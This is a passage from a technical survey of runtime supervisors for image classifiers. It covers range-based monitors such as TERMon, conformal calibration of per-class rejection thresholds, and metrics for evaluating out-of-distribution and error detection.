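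To avoid the 63% problem, TERMon aims for a total false rejection rate of 1% and divides it equally among the eight numbers. Each number gets 0.125%, with 0.0625% for values that are too low and 0.0625% for values that are too high. TERMon flagged 1.03% of 8,000 ordinary CIFAR-10 test images, including misclassified ones. But each class has only 5,000 training images, so each end of each range depends on about three unusual images.

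The table compares the share of predictions flagged by TERMon, by a version of it that uses one set of ranges for all classes, and by the Mahalanobis distance computed from the same eight numbers. All the results come from one small network trained on CIFAR-10. FGSM and PGD are standard attacks that alter an image in one step and in several small steps, respectively. The figures for them cover only attacks that fooled the network.

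| Condition | TERMon (%) | One set of ranges (%) | Mahalanobis (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary test images | 1.03 | 0.96 | 1 |
| Harmful faults in 32-bit weights, average | 88.1 | 88.1 | – |
| House numbers (SVHN) | 13.6 | – | 4.9 |
| PGD attacks | 16.1 | 4.1 | 2.5 |
| FGSM attacks | 1.3 | – | about 1 |

TERMon works best on corrupted weights. Sateesan and Dushku flipped 1 to 500 random bits in the weights, in three sequences, and tested the network at six points in each. With 32-bit weights, eight of the 18 corrupted networks kept their accuracy, and TERMon flagged only 1.0% to 1.1% of their predictions. The other ten lost 50 to 74 percentage points of accuracy, and TERMon flagged 66.5% to 100% of their predictions. It can therefore distinguish harmful faults from harmless ones, which is useful where repairs are expensive.

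The 18 networks aren't independent, because faults accumulate within each sequence. With 8-bit weights, TERMon flagged every prediction of the five damaged networks, but all five contained weights that no longer represented a number, which a much simpler check would also find. Class-specific ranges made no difference to the average for 32-bit faults either, because the faults pushed the monitored numbers outside every class's normal range.

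Class-specific ranges helped TERMon detect PGD attacks, raising the share flagged from 4.1% to 16.1%. An attack changes the predicted class, so TERMon compares the input with the ranges for the new class, and the input's activations may be unusual for that class. About five out of six attacks still passed, even though the attacker didn't know about the monitor.

Most unfamiliar images also passed. Giving the Mahalanobis detector 224 more channel averages raised its detection rate on house numbers only from 4.9% to 5.4%. Sateesan and Dushku explain that difficult CIFAR-10 images also produce uncertain predictions, so a limit lenient enough for 99% of familiar images also accepts most house numbers. The entropy of the output, a measure of uncertainty, separated house numbers from familiar images with an AUROC of 0.836, but detected only 2.8% of the house numbers at a false rejection rate of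 1%. Among photographs corrupted at the strongest setting, TERMon flagged 76.2% of those with altered contrast, which directly changes the standard deviation of the input, but only 15.3% of foggy images and at most 5.7% for every other corruption.

If a fault persists, a supervisor can combine evidence over time. TERMon raises an alarm when it flags at least two of three consecutive predictions. If it flags each one independently with probability $p$, the probability of an alarm is

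$$3p^2(1-p) + p^3$$

For a stream of house numbers, with $p = 0.136$, this is about 5% for any three predictions. For ordinary images it is 0.03%, so a camera taking 30 images per second would produce a false alarm roughly every two minutes. Requiring four flags in six predictions reduces this to one false alarm in about nine million predictions, or one every three and a half days for the same camera. It would still detect the weakest of the harmful 32-bit faults within twelve predictions 94% of the time. These figures assume that predictions are independent, but consecutive video frames are usually very similar, so one unusual but harmless scene could trigger several flags in a row.

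### Storage and running time

Ranges take little storage because their size doesn't depend on the number of training images. Wu, Falcone and Bensalem (2021), in *Customizable Reference Runtime Monitoring of Neural Networks using Resolution Boxes*, considered more flexible shapes but chose boxes after a preliminary study, partly because of the memory and computation needed to store and check the alternatives.

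The table estimates the storage needed to monitor 1,000 units in a network with 1,000 classes, each with 1,000 training images, if every stored number takes 32 bits. The last column counts the values a supervisor has to check for one input.

| Record | Storage | Values checked per input |
|---|---|---|
| One box per class | 8 MB | 1,000 |
| 31 boxes per class | 248 MB | 31,000 |
| 31 boxes per class, all classes weighted | 248 MB | 31 million |
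| On/off pattern of every training image | 125 MB | 1 million (single bits) |
| SENA's representatives, 10% of images | 400 MB | 100,000 |
| Octagon for each class | 8 GB | 1 million |

A supervisor that checks only the predicted class does the same amount of work however many classes there are. If it weights all classes, the work grows with their number, although a designer could skip classes with negligible probabilities. Octagons take much more work as the number of units grows, because doubling the units quadruples the number of pairs. Full Gram matrices have the same problem, but Sastry and Oore also use sums over each row, which need only one pair of bounds per channel.

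On/off patterns take little space per image, but finding the nearest one can be slow. Cheng and colleagues store them in a binary decision diagram, a compact chain of yes-or-no questions with at most one per unit. Checking a pattern is then fast, but building the diagram is practical only up to about 200 units. They monitored only 21 of the 84 units in the traffic sign network. When Henzinger and colleagues tried to monitor all 84 units of a similar layer, their 8 GB laptop ran out of memory. On a smaller network, checking 10,000 digits took 17 seconds with on/off patterns in one layer and 2 seconds with boxes in four layers.

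The checks can take little time compared with running the network. On CIFAR-100, Yahiaoui and colleagues needed 4 seconds to run the network on the whole test set and another 0.8 seconds to compute the violation counts for the predicted classes. Building the boxes took a minute, most of it spent running the training images through the network.

TERMon makes its decision in two clock cycles, about 15 billionths of a second at the chip's highest speed, not counting the time to compute the eight numbers, which the prototype does in software. Its ranges and patterns take up only 5,760 bits for ten classes, but doubling the number of classes quadruples the storage for patterns. This is because the hardware checks all classes in parallel, comparing each number with the bounds of every class, and stores a pattern for each class that covers all of those comparisons. With 1,000 classes, the patterns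 would need about 32 million bits and the ranges 256,000. A version that looked up only the predicted class's ranges would avoid this growth.

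## How is each class's threshold set, and what does it guarantee?

Whichever score a supervisor uses, the designer has to set the highest acceptable value for each class. Designers usually base these thresholds on the scores of a calibration set, which contains familiar inputs that the network never trained on. With enough examples per class, this limits false rejections for any score, however its values are distributed, but it doesn't guarantee that the supervisor will reject any of the inputs it should.

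### The calibration rule

For a target false rejection rate $\alpha$, the procedure is:

1. Run the calibration inputs through the network and group them by predicted class.
2. Compute the anomaly score of each input.
3. In a group of $n$ inputs, sort the scores and use the $k$-th smallest as the threshold for that class, where $k = \lceil (n+1)(1-\alpha) \rceil$.
4. At run time, reject a prediction if its score exceeds the threshold of the predicted class.

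Suppose the network labels 100 calibration inputs "cat" and $\alpha$ is 5%. Then $(n+1)(1-\alpha)$ is 95.95, which rounds up to 96, so the threshold is the 96th smallest score.

Now a new familiar input arrives, and the network labels it "cat" too. Assume that this input is exchangeable with the 100 calibration inputs, meaning that every ordering of the 101 scores is equally likely. The new score then has the same chance of taking any of the 101 places in the ranking, and it exceeds the threshold only if it takes one of the top five. The probability of that is 5/101, or 4.95%. In general, for familiar inputs,

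$$P(s > \tau_{\hat{y}} \mid \hat{y}) \le \alpha$$

The "+1" in the formula accounts for the new input's place in the ranking. Without it, the threshold would be the 95th smallest score and the rate would be 6/101, slightly above 5%.

Many papers express the same rule as a p-value, the share of scores at least as extreme as the new one, counting the new one itself:

$$p = \frac{1 + \#\{i : s_i \ge s\}}{n+1}$$

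The supervisor rejects the prediction if $p \le \alpha$. This is a form of conformal prediction, a family of methods that turn the scores of any trained model into decisions with a known error rate. *Polysemantic Dropout* (2025) applies it to language models specialised in one field. Its score depends on how much dropout (randomly switching off units) a model tolerates, not on distances or ranges, but the limit on false alarms is the same.

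### What the guarantee leaves out

This calculation does not use the scores of OOD inputs. A supervisor that gave every input a random score would satisfy the guarantee, but it would reject only 5% of OOD inputs, the same rate as for in-distribution inputs. *Geometrically Constrained Outlier Synthesis* (2026) notes that controlling false alarms in this way often reduces detection.

The guarantee also fails if future familiar inputs aren't exchangeable with the calibration inputs in their group, for example because of fog or label shift. Consecutive video frames are a less obvious problem, because 1,000 frames of the same ten trucks provide far less information than 1,000 separate photographs.

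### Which calibration inputs belong in a group?

Some inputs that the network labels "truck" aren't trucks, and whether the designer keeps them in the calibration set can matter a great deal. Suppose the network labels 1,000 familiar inputs "truck", 200 of these predictions are wrong, and every wrong one scores higher than every correct one.

If the designer keeps all 1,000, the threshold accepts about 950 of them. The supervisor then rejects about 50 similar predictions per 1,000, all of them wrong, and accepts the other 150 wrong ones. It accepts these even though the score separates correct from wrong predictions perfectly, because rejecting a wrong prediction on a familiar input counts as a false rejection under the guarantee.

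If the designer sets the threshold using only the 800 correct predictions, the threshold is lower. The supervisor then rejects about 40 correct predictions and all 200 wrong ones. The guarantee now covers only correct predictions, so it doesn't limit the total share of rejections, which is 24% here. This choice is better for a supervisor meant to reject wrong predictions. It is also more robust to label shift, because all correct "truck" predictions come from one true class.

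A third option is to group the calibration inputs by true class. But the supervisor knows only the predicted class, so it will sometimes apply the threshold of the wrong group. Haroush, Frostig and colleagues (2021), in *A Statistical Framework for Efficient Out of Distribution Detection*, give a bound on the overall false rejection rate, counting misclassified inputs, for a network with accuracy $a$:

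$$P(\text{false rejection}) \le \alpha\, a + (1 - a)$$

At $\alpha = 5\%$, this bound is about 12% for a network with 93% accuracy and 31% for one with 73%. The bound covers the case where the supervisor rejects every misclassified input, which would be a good result.

The proof has a small gap because it assumes that correctly classified inputs of a class are no more likely to be rejected than the class as a whole. This is usually true because misclassified inputs tend to look less typical, but the calibration rule doesn't guarantee it. Without this assumption, the bound becomes $\alpha + (1-a)$, which makes little difference at these accuracies.

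Haroush and colleagues also describe a supervisor that computes a p-value for every class and rejects an input only if all of them are at most $\alpha$. Its false rejection rate stays below $\alpha$ however often the network is wrong, because it always checks the true class. But like a supervisor that uses the distance to the nearest class, it accepts a dog labelled "cat" if the dog's activations are typical of dogs.

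### How many examples does a class need?

If a class has 18 calibration inputs and $\alpha = 5\%$, $k$ is 19, but only 18 scores exist. The threshold is then infinite, so the supervisor never rejects a prediction of that class. A finite threshold requires at least $1/\alpha - 1$ calibration inputs, which is 19 at 5% and 99 at 1%.

Even a finite threshold can be far off. The 5% limit is an average over all the calibration sets the designer might have drawn, but the designer has only one. If the scores are independent and have no ties, the rate that a particular threshold produces on new inputs follows a beta distribution:

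$$\text{realised rate} \sim \text{Beta}(l,\ n + 1 - l), \qquad l = \lfloor (n+1)\alpha \rfloor$$

The table gives the results for $\alpha = 5\%$. The last column is the range that contains the realised rate 95% of the time.

| Calibration inputs in the class | Threshold | Average false rejection rate | Standard deviation (points) | 95% range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 18 | none | 0% | – | – |
| 19 | largest score | 5.0% | 4.8 | 0.1% to 17.6% |
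| 50 | 2nd largest | 3.9% | 2.7 | 0.5% to 10.6% |
| 100 | 5th largest | 5.0% | 2.1 | 1.6% to 9.9% |
| 1,000 | 50th largest | 5.0% | 0.7 | 3.7% to 6.4% |

The ImageNet validation set has 50 images per class. If a designer used all of them for calibration, about 25 of the 1,000 classes would have a false rejection rate above 10.6% by chance alone, and another 25 would have one below 0.5%. Separate thresholds are meant to even out the rates across classes, but calibrating them on so few images introduces considerable unevenness.

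A designer who wants a guarantee for the specific thresholds in use can pick a higher score from the sorted list. *Calibrated Alarm Thresholds for Compact Fire and Smoke Detectors* (2026) describes a method of this kind by Tong and colleagues, which keeps the error on one class below a chosen level with high probability instead of on average. A class needs at least 59 examples for 95% confidence that its false rejection rate is at most 5%. With 100 examples, the threshold moves from the fifth largest score to the second largest, which lowers the average false rejection rate to 2% but makes the supervisor miss more bad predictions. With 1,000 examples, the average is 3.9%, so the extra confidence requires much less leniency.

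### Borrowing examples from other classes

Most research on small calibration groups concerns a slightly different task, in which the system returns a set of plausible classes instead of a single label. A class belongs to the set if the input's score for that class doesn't exceed the class's threshold. The aim is that, for every class $y$,

$$P(y \in \text{set} \mid \text{true class is } y) \ge 1 - \alpha$$

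Leaving the true class out of a conformal prediction set corresponds to a false rejection by a supervisor, so conformal methods apply to supervisors fairly directly, and so do their difficulties. *Conformal Prediction Meets Long-tail Classification* (2025) points out that thresholds for classes with few examples are very noisy and often lead to overly large sets. In a supervisor, overly large sets would correspond to accepting too many predictions.

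*Class-Conditional Conformal Prediction with Many Classes* (2023) sorts classes into clusters and computes one threshold per cluster. Ten classes with ten examples each have too few for separate thresholds, but together they have 100. Classes that fit into no cluster get the threshold computed from all the calibration data. The error limit applies to each cluster as a whole, so half the classes in a cluster could have a false rejection rate of 2% and the other half 8%, and the cluster would still average 5%. The limit holds for each class only if all classes in a cluster have the same score distribution.

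A distribution is hard to estimate from ten examples, so the classes that most need a cluster are the hardest to assign to one. *A comparative study of conformal prediction methods for valid uncertainty quantification* (2024) also tries grouping classes by a known hierarchy, which doesn't require scores. For example, a designer could group dog breeds together, but their scores may not be similar.

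*Conformal Prediction for Long-Tailed Classification* (Ding, Fermanian and Salmon, 2025) instead uses a weighted average of the class's own threshold and the shared one. In the earlier example with normally distributed scores, equally weighting class A's threshold of 3.64 and the shared threshold of 6.92 gives 5.28. The averaged threshold rejects an input only if at least one of the two original thresholds would. If each of those rejects at most 5% of all familiar inputs, the averaged threshold rejects at most 10%. This limit applies to all classes together, not to each class separately.

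A class may also have no calibration examples. *Predicted Class Correction* (2026) uses the weights in the network's last layer to predict how far such a class's threshold should be from the shared one. It learns this relationship from classes that do have examples, then calibrates one common shift for all classes. The guarantee again covers only the overall rate. According to the paper, fewer than about 35 test examples per class are too few to demonstrate an improvement in the worst class, even with perfect thresholds.

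### Why training examples make poor calibration data

Training examples look more typical than new inputs because both the network and the class statistics were fitted to them. This makes the training set a poor choice for calibrating the thresholds, even though it is usually the largest collection of labelled inputs a designer has.

Estimating the class statistics can alone make the false rejection rate much higher than intended. Suppose a designer estimates a class's mean and covariance from 1,000 training examples with 128 normally distributed features. The squared Mahalanobis distances of these examples average about 128, and 95% of them are below about 153, so the designer sets the threshold there and expects to reject 5% of new inputs from the class. But the squared distances of new inputs average about 147, and about 36% of them exceed the threshold.

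Training adds a further error because it fits the network's weights to those inputs. Both errors disappear if the designer sets the final threshold on held-out data. The class statistics can still come from the training set, because poorly estimated statistics affect held-out and new inputs equally.

Haroush and colleagues used this division in a check on CIFAR-10 and SVHN. They took the statistics for the intermediate steps from the training set, calibrated the final score on 800 held-out images per class, and tested it on another 200. The p-values were evenly spread between 0 and 1, as they should be for familiar inputs. The paper's main results lack this protection because the group used only training data for the statistics, to match earlier work, and then chose the threshold on the test images so that 5% of familiar ones were rejected. This seems to have made no difference to detection.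 Across the 12 combinations tested both ways, the average share of OOD images detected was 98.1% with both methods.

### Combining several layers into one p-value

A supervisor that monitors every layer has thousands of statistics for each input, and has to reduce them to one number before it can apply a threshold. MaSF, the method from Haroush and colleagues' paper that DROOD later competed with, does this in stages:

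1. For each channel, take the largest activation in the image and compare it with the values for the class's training images. This gives a p-value that is small if the activation is unusually low or unusually high.
2. Combine the $m$ channels of a layer with Simes' method, which sorts their p-values $q_{(1)} \le \dots \le q_{(m)}$ and computes $\min_i \frac{m}{i}\, q_{(i)}$.
3. Convert the result to a p-value for the layer by comparing it with the results for the class's training images. Without this step, layers with many channels would dominate.
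4. Combine the layers with Fisher's method, which computes $-2\sum_l \ln q_l$.
5. Compare that sum with the sums for held-out images of the class, which gives the final p-value.

Simes' method responds to a few extreme values and Fisher's to many moderate ones. If four channels have p-values of 0.01, 0.2, 0.4 and 0.6, Simes' method gives 0.04, and Fisher's gives 0.054 if the channels are independent. If all four p-values are 0.15 instead, Fisher's result barely changes, at 0.056, but Simes' rises to 0.15.

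The last step corrects for the dependence between layers. The standard formula for Fisher's method assumes that the layers' p-values are independent. If three layers always had identical p-values, a supervisor set for 5% false rejections using this formula would produce 12%.

MaSF detected 96.4% of OOD images on average at a false rejection rate of 5%, over 18 combinations of network, training set and OOD set. Using Fisher's method for the channels as well lowered this to 95.3%, and replacing the largest activation with the average lowered it to 91.1%. The number of layers mattered much more, as the best version that used a single layer near the output detected only 64.7%. Using a random tenth of the channels in every layer still detected 95.2%, so each layer probably contains a lot of repeated evidence.

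### A p-value that means the opposite

*p-DkNN* (Dziedzic, Rabanser and colleagues, 2022) rejects an input by default and accepts it only if there is significant evidence for one class. A 5% significance level in such a test is meant to limit wrong acceptances rather than false rejections.

For each layer, p-DkNN finds the held-out examples whose activations are closest to those of the new input. It tests whether some class is closer than the others on average, and if so, it compares the classes in pairs. It then averages the p-values over the layers and doubles the result, which gives a valid p-value however strongly the layers depend on each other. If the smallest final p-value is below the chosen level, p-DkNN returns the class with the strongest evidence.

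Doubling the average p-value is very conservative. For three layers with p-values of 0.01, 0.02 and 0.3, it gives 0.22, while Fisher's method gives 0.0035 if the p-values are independent. Dziedzic and colleagues report that a strict version rejected 10% of ordinary handwritten digits, although the network classified about 99% of them correctly. They therefore gave more weight to the deeper layers.

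The tests also measure only whether the input is closer to one class than to the others, not whether it is familiar. An OOD input far from every class can easily be closer to one of them, so p-DkNN needs a separate check that rejects inputs too far outside the region the predicted class occupies. In an experiment with three artificial clusters of points, every rejection of a distant fourth cluster came from this check and none from the significance tests, so the tests' significance level gave no protection there.

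On real images, Dziedzic and colleagues adjusted the methods to accept nearly the same share of familiar inputs. p-DkNN then accepted fewer OOD images than the network's own confidence score in five of eight comparisons, but it still accepted 16% to 41% of the OOD images.

### Setting thresholds with examples of bad predictions

Calibration on familiar inputs uses no examples of what the supervisor is supposed to catch, so some designers instead choose the threshold that best separates good predictions from bad ones, as SENA does with training errors. *Reject Threshold Adaptation for Open-Set Model Attribution of Deepfake Audio* (Yan, Yi and colleagues, 2024) does this for a classifier that identifies which system produced a piece of synthetic speech. The network reconstructs each training recording twice, once with the correct class label and once with a wrong one. The method then sets each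 class's threshold from the distributions of the two kinds of reconstruction error. Average accuracy, counting correct rejections, was 70.1%, compared with 62.4% for OpenMax. But the method changes both the score and the threshold, so the gain may not come from the thresholds. It also offers no guarantee on false rejections.

Dang and colleagues studied which examples a designer should use for this purpose. They compared four sets of data for choosing a threshold:

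- familiar inputs only, including those the network misclassifies
- familiar inputs and examples of the threat that the supervisor will face
- familiar inputs and examples of eight other threats
- familiar inputs, the actual threat and the eight others

The experiment combined three training sets (CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and SVHN), two networks for each, and four supervisors (the Mahalanobis distance, the boxes of Henzinger and colleagues, MSP and energy). It tested each of these 24 combinations against nine threats, giving 216 cases. Four sets of data and two ways of choosing the best threshold brought the total to 1,728 results.

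The group first chose thresholds by the F1 score, which balances the share of wrong predictions the supervisor rejects (recall) against the share of its rejections that are justified (precision). In 116 of 864 experiments, this produced a supervisor that rejected everything. That can happen when most of the examples are bad. If 90% of the predictions are wrong, rejecting them all gives a precision of 0.9, a recall of 1 and an F1 score of 0.95. The group then tried two remedies: rebalancing the examples before computing F1, and using the g-mean, which doesn't depend on how common bad predictions are:

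$$\text{g-mean} = \sqrt{\text{share of wrong predictions rejected} \times \text{share of correct predictions accepted}}$$

Thresholds chosen with examples of the actual threat worked best. Adding examples of the eight other threats made the results worse, and with those included, examples of the actual threat no longer helped. When the designer doesn't know the threat, Dang and colleagues recommend using only familiar inputs and choosing the threshold by the g-mean. This gave a better g-mean than adding other threats and using the rebalanced F1 ($p = 3 \times 10^{-10}$), with no significant difference in F1 ($p = 0.2$).

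These p-values probably overstate the certainty, because the 216 cases reuse the same six networks and four scores. The published comparisons also rank the options without showing how much better one is than another.

The study found that g-mean thresholds beat the usual 95% threshold on both balanced measures, but they may not be better for every system. Suppose a network with 93% accuracy makes 10,000 predictions. One threshold rejects 50% of the wrong predictions and 5% of the correct ones, for a g-mean of 0.69. Another rejects 80% of the wrong ones and 20% of the correct ones, for a g-mean of 0.80. The second rejects 210 more wrong predictions, but also 1,395 more correct ones. Whether that is worthwhile depends on how harmful it is to accept a wrong prediction compared with rejecting a correct one, which the g-mean doesn't measure.

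### Groups other than classes

The calibration rule works for any grouping that the supervisor can observe at run time. *Box-conditional Hypothesis Testing for Out-of-Distribution Object Detection* (Lee, Park and Kang, 2026) applies it to object detectors, which draw a box around each object in an image and label it. Small objects and objects cut off by the edge of the image tend to look unusual even when they are familiar. The paper's supervisor, PLUM, therefore groups boxes by size and by whether they touch the edge. It compares each box's Mahalanobis distance to the nearest class only with the distances for familiar boxes in the same group.

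The table shows results for one detector, Faster R-CNN, trained on everyday photographs (PASCAL-VOC) or driving scenes (BDD100K). The false rejection rates are the lowest and highest among the groups when the target is 5%. The last row also includes a correction for differences in size within each group.

| Groups | False rejections, photographs | AUROC, photographs | False rejections, driving | AUROC, driving |
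|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.05% to 20.1% | 0.742 | 0.0% to 36.6% | 0.944 |
| Size | 2.5% to 6.3% | 0.918 | 3.4% to 36.2% | 0.962 |
| Size and edge | 0.8% to 7.4% | 0.918 | 2.6% to 5.3% | 0.959 |
| Size and edge, corrected | 0.8% to 7.5% | 0.930 | 2.6% to 5.8% | 0.963 |

Here, separate thresholds made the rates more even and also greatly improved detection on the photographs. But with a second detector, Deformable DETR, grouping lowered the AUROC on driving scenes from 0.958 to 0.944. Only 2.7% of the familiar boxes touched the edge, compared with about a third of the OOD boxes, so touching the edge was a sign of an OOD object, and equalizing the false rejection rates discards that information. The loss might not matter in practice, since the familiar and OOD images came from different collections and the edge effect could be specific to them.

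PLUM takes its comparison boxes from images on which the detector was trained, which violates the assumption behind the guarantee, but the effect was small. Lee and colleagues checked every group at targets of 1%, 5% and 10%, and no false rejection rate exceeded its target by more than chance could explain. The rate was too low in 23 of 93 checks, compared with about five expected by chance. The effect may have been small partly because they computed the class statistics and the thresholds from separate sets of training images, which avoids the error in the Gaussian example above.

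Small groups were a problem here too. At a 1% target, PLUM could not reject anything in the two groups of the largest boxes in the driving scenes because they had only 68 and 97 comparison boxes. Splitting groups further by predicted class would make this worse. The smallest group in the photographs had 217 boxes, so dividing it among the 20 PASCAL-VOC classes would leave about 11 for each, too few to set a threshold even at a 5% target.

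## How is a supervisor tested?

A supervisor can fail by accepting a bad prediction or by rejecting a good one. Researchers test it on labelled inputs and count both kinds of failure. Most papers condense these counts into one or two metrics, and the choice of metric can change which supervisor looks best.

### A test with 1,000 inputs

Suppose a test set has 800 familiar inputs, of which the network misclassifies 40, and 200 OOD inputs that belong to none of its classes. The supervisor makes these decisions:

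| Inputs | Total | Rejected | Accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar, correctly classified | 760 | 40 | 720 |
| Familiar, misclassified | 40 | 16 | 24 |
| OOD | 200 | 150 | 50 |
| All | 1,000 | 206 | 794 |

The supervisor accepts 794 of the 1,000 predictions, so its coverage, the share of predictions it accepts, is 79.4%. Without the supervisor, 240 predictions are wrong, an error rate of 24%. Of the accepted predictions, 74 are wrong, so the selective risk, the error rate among accepted predictions, is 9.3%.

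The false rejection rate is 5.3% (40 of 760) if it covers only correct predictions, and 7% (56 of 800) if it also covers misclassified familiar inputs. The second version penalises a supervisor for catching the network's mistakes. If this supervisor rejected all 40 misclassified familiar inputs, its rate under the second version would rise to 10%, although its selective risk would fall to 6.5%.

Selective risk also depends on the mix of inputs. It would be 3.9% with 20 OOD inputs instead of 200 and the same rejection rates, so selective risks from tests with different mixes aren't comparable. Dario and colleagues therefore report three quantities separately: the wrong predictions a monitor removes (safety gain), the wrong ones it lets through (residual hazard) and the correct ones it rejects (availability cost). In this example, the counts are 166, 74 and 40.

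### AUROC and the 95% point

All these figures change with the threshold. The AUROC needs no threshold because it measures how well the score ranks OOD inputs above familiar ones. Many papers also compute an error AUROC, which measures how well the score ranks wrong predictions above correct ones. The two AUROCs can differ widely for the same supervisor.

A supervisor that ranks inputs well on average can still perform poorly at the threshold a designer needs. Suppose familiar scores are normally distributed with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. One kind of OOD input has mean 1.5 and standard deviation 1, and another has mean 2.37 and standard deviation 2. The AUROC is 0.86 for both. With a threshold that rejects 5% of familiar inputs, the supervisor misses 56% of the first kind and 36% of the second. With one that rejects 40%, it misses 11% of the first kind and 14% of the second.

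The usual alternative is the share of OOD inputs accepted when the threshold is set to accept 95% of familiar ones. Papers often call this the false positive rate at 95% true positive rate, with familiar inputs as the "positives", as in *Quantifying the Uncertainty of Foundation Models with Singular Value Ensembles* (2026). Henriksson and colleagues use the opposite convention, so a false positive in their tables is a familiar input that is wrongly rejected. The 95% measure describes only one threshold, though a realistic one. The 95% is also an average over all classes, so the share accepted can differ greatly between classes.

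Neither measure shows what share of rejections are justified. Suppose a supervisor catches 64% of OOD inputs and rejects 5% of familiar ones. On a test set that is half OOD, 93% of its rejections are OOD inputs. If only one input in 1,000 is OOD, that share falls to 1.3%. Because bad predictions are usually rare, Weiss and Tonella (2022), in *Uncertainty Quantification for Deep Neural Networks*, prefer average precision, which averages the share of justified rejections over all thresholds. But it is only realistic if bad predictions are as rare in the test set as in use.

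### Risk and coverage

A risk-coverage curve shows how the error rate changes as the supervisor accepts more predictions. To draw it, researchers sort the $N$ inputs from the lowest anomaly score to the highest and compute the error rate $R_k$ among the first $k$. The area under the curve (AURC) is the average of these error rates, so lower is better:

$$\text{AURC} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{k=1}^{N} R_k$$

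Supervisors that count range violations give many inputs the same score, so the result depends on how the program orders those inputs. *ShiftGuard* (2026) solves this by using the expected error rate under a random order within each group of tied inputs.

*A Call to Reflect on Evaluation Practices for Failure Detection* (Jaeger, Lüth and colleagues, 2022) recommends AURC because the error AUROC does not account for how many mistakes the network makes. This matters when a method changes the network. Suppose a network makes 40 mistakes and the error AUROC is 0.80. A change in training then adds 60 mistakes, all of which score higher than every correct prediction. The error AUROC rises to about 0.92, although the network now makes 100 mistakes instead of 40.

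AURC depends on both the network's error rate and how well the scores rank its errors, so it can be unclear which is responsible for a result. For a network that is wrong 24% of the time, AURC is 0.24 with random scores and about 0.031 with a perfect ranking. For a network that is wrong 5% of the time, the values are 0.05 and 0.0013. *When should we trust the annotation?* (2026) therefore rescales AURC so that a perfect ranking gets 0 and a random one gets 1. *Selective Prediction and Uncertainty-Aware Referral for Pap Smear Classification* (2026) cites work by Zhou and colleagues showing that AURC is also biased and noisy on finite samples. Because it has only 917 images, the paper reports the result for each split of the data as well as the pooled figure.

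### Should confident mistakes count for more?

AURC gives a lot of weight to mistakes with low anomaly scores, because the supervisor accepts them at almost every threshold and they make up a large share of the few predictions accepted at the strictest thresholds. *Revisiting Reweighted Risk for Calibration* (2025) gives the weight of a mistake as $-\ln u$, where $u$ is the share of all inputs with an anomaly score no higher than the mistake's. The weight is 0.69 for a mistake in the middle of the ranking and 4.6 for one at the 1% mark.

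Traub, Bungert and colleagues (2024), in *Overcoming Common Flaws in the Evaluation of Selective Classification Systems*, consider this excessive. The group includes several of the researchers who had recommended AURC two years earlier. They propose counting accepted mistakes as a share of all inputs, which they call the generalised risk. In the 1,000-input example it is 7.4%, compared with a selective risk of 9.3%. The area under its curve, the AUGRC, depends only on the network's accuracy $a$ and the error AUROC:

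$$\text{AUGRC} = (1-\text{AUROC})\,a\,(1-a) + \tfrac{1}{2}(1-a)^2$$

The weight of a mistake now decreases linearly from the lowest anomaly score to the highest, which can reverse the ranking of two supervisors. The table shows two supervisors for a network that makes four mistakes in 20 predictions. Position 1 is the prediction with the lowest anomaly score.

| Supervisor | Positions of the mistakes | Error AUROC | AURC | AUGRC |
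|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 1, 18, 19, 20 | 0.75 | 0.195 | 0.060 |
| Second | 9, 13, 16, 19 | 0.73 | 0.088 | 0.0625 |

The first supervisor ranks predictions slightly better overall, but its AURC is more than twice as high because of one confident mistake. Traub and colleagues found the same effect on CIFAR-10, where the method with the less accurate network and the worse ranking had the better AURC. Four of the other method's 446 mistakes caused most of the difference, and the images in such confident mistakes were ambiguous or mislabelled. AURC may therefore partly measure flaws in the test set.

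Traub and colleagues compared 13 scores on six datasets and found that the top three changed on five of the datasets when they replaced AURC with AUGRC. This doesn't establish which measure is better. A designer who plans to accept only the 10% of predictions with the lowest anomaly scores has good reason to care about confident mistakes. For such cases, the group suggests computing AUGRC over only the relevant range.

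Recent papers haven't settled on a measure. *ShiftGuard* reports AURC, the error AUROC, and the selective risk at 50%, 70%, 80% and 90% coverage. *What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?* (2025) warns that a better error AUROC doesn't guarantee a better trade-off between accuracy and coverage. *UtilityBench* (2026), a study of language models, proves that AURC, like any measure based only on the order of right and wrong answers, can't distinguish minor mistakes from serious ones. AUGRC has the same limitation if every mistake counts as 1, but it can also give mistakes different weights.

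### Testing thresholds that differ between classes

The ordinary AUROC can't show the effect of class-specific thresholds because it compares raw scores across all classes. One remedy is to compute it from class-normalised scores.

The table uses the earlier example of two equally common classes, where both familiar and OOD inputs tend to score lower when the network labels them A than when it labels them B.

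| OOD inputs labelled A | AUROC, raw score | AUROC, class-normalised score |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.96 | 0.92 |
| Half | 0.84 | 0.94 |
| All | 0.73 | 0.95 |

A paper that reported only the first column would give no evidence about the class-specific rule. The second column also has a weakness, because it depends on how the score is rescaled. Subtracting each class's threshold from the score gives the same decisions as normalising the score and applying a common limit, but it generally gives a different AUROC, because the two rescaled scores rank inputs differently away from the thresholds.

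It is therefore better to test the actual decisions as well. The designer sets a single threshold for all classes and a separate threshold for each class, using the same calibration data and the same target for false rejections. The designer then runs both supervisors on new test data and reports the false rejections and missed bad predictions for each. Both must use the same anomaly score, or the comparison can't separate the effect of the thresholds from that of the score.

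The false rejection rate of each class shows whether the thresholds even out the rates, but some classes will have high observed rates by chance even if the true rates are equal. If 100 classes have 100 test inputs each and every true rate is 5%, the highest observed rate will typically be about 11%. A useful report therefore gives the number of inputs in each class and compares the spread of rates with what chance would produce. It should also show which classes the network assigns OOD inputs to, since this largely determines whether separate thresholds help.

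### The framework of Henriksson and colleagues

In their 2019 paper, Henriksson and colleagues proposed a standard set of tests so that researchers could compare supervisors on the same data and the same network. It has six test cases:

- handwritten digits, with characters from other alphabets as OOD inputs
- CIFAR-10, with TinyImageNet
- simulated motorway driving in sunshine, with the same scenes in fog
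- simulated motorway driving in sunshine, with city streets
- real daytime driving in dry weather, with night driving
- real daytime driving in dry weather, with rain

The framework uses four plots and seven measures for each case. The plots are the ROC curve (detections against false rejections), the precision-recall curve, the score distributions and the risk-coverage curve. The table gives the values of the seven measures for a supervisor that applies the softmax baseline to VGG16, an image network with 91.9% accuracy on CIFAR-10. The test used 10,000 familiar and 10,000 OOD images.

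| Measure | Result |
|---|---|
| AUROC | 0.857 |
| Area under the precision-recall curve | 0.836 |
| OOD images caught at 5% false rejections | 28.4% |
| Share of rejections that are OOD when it catches 95% of them | 62.3% |
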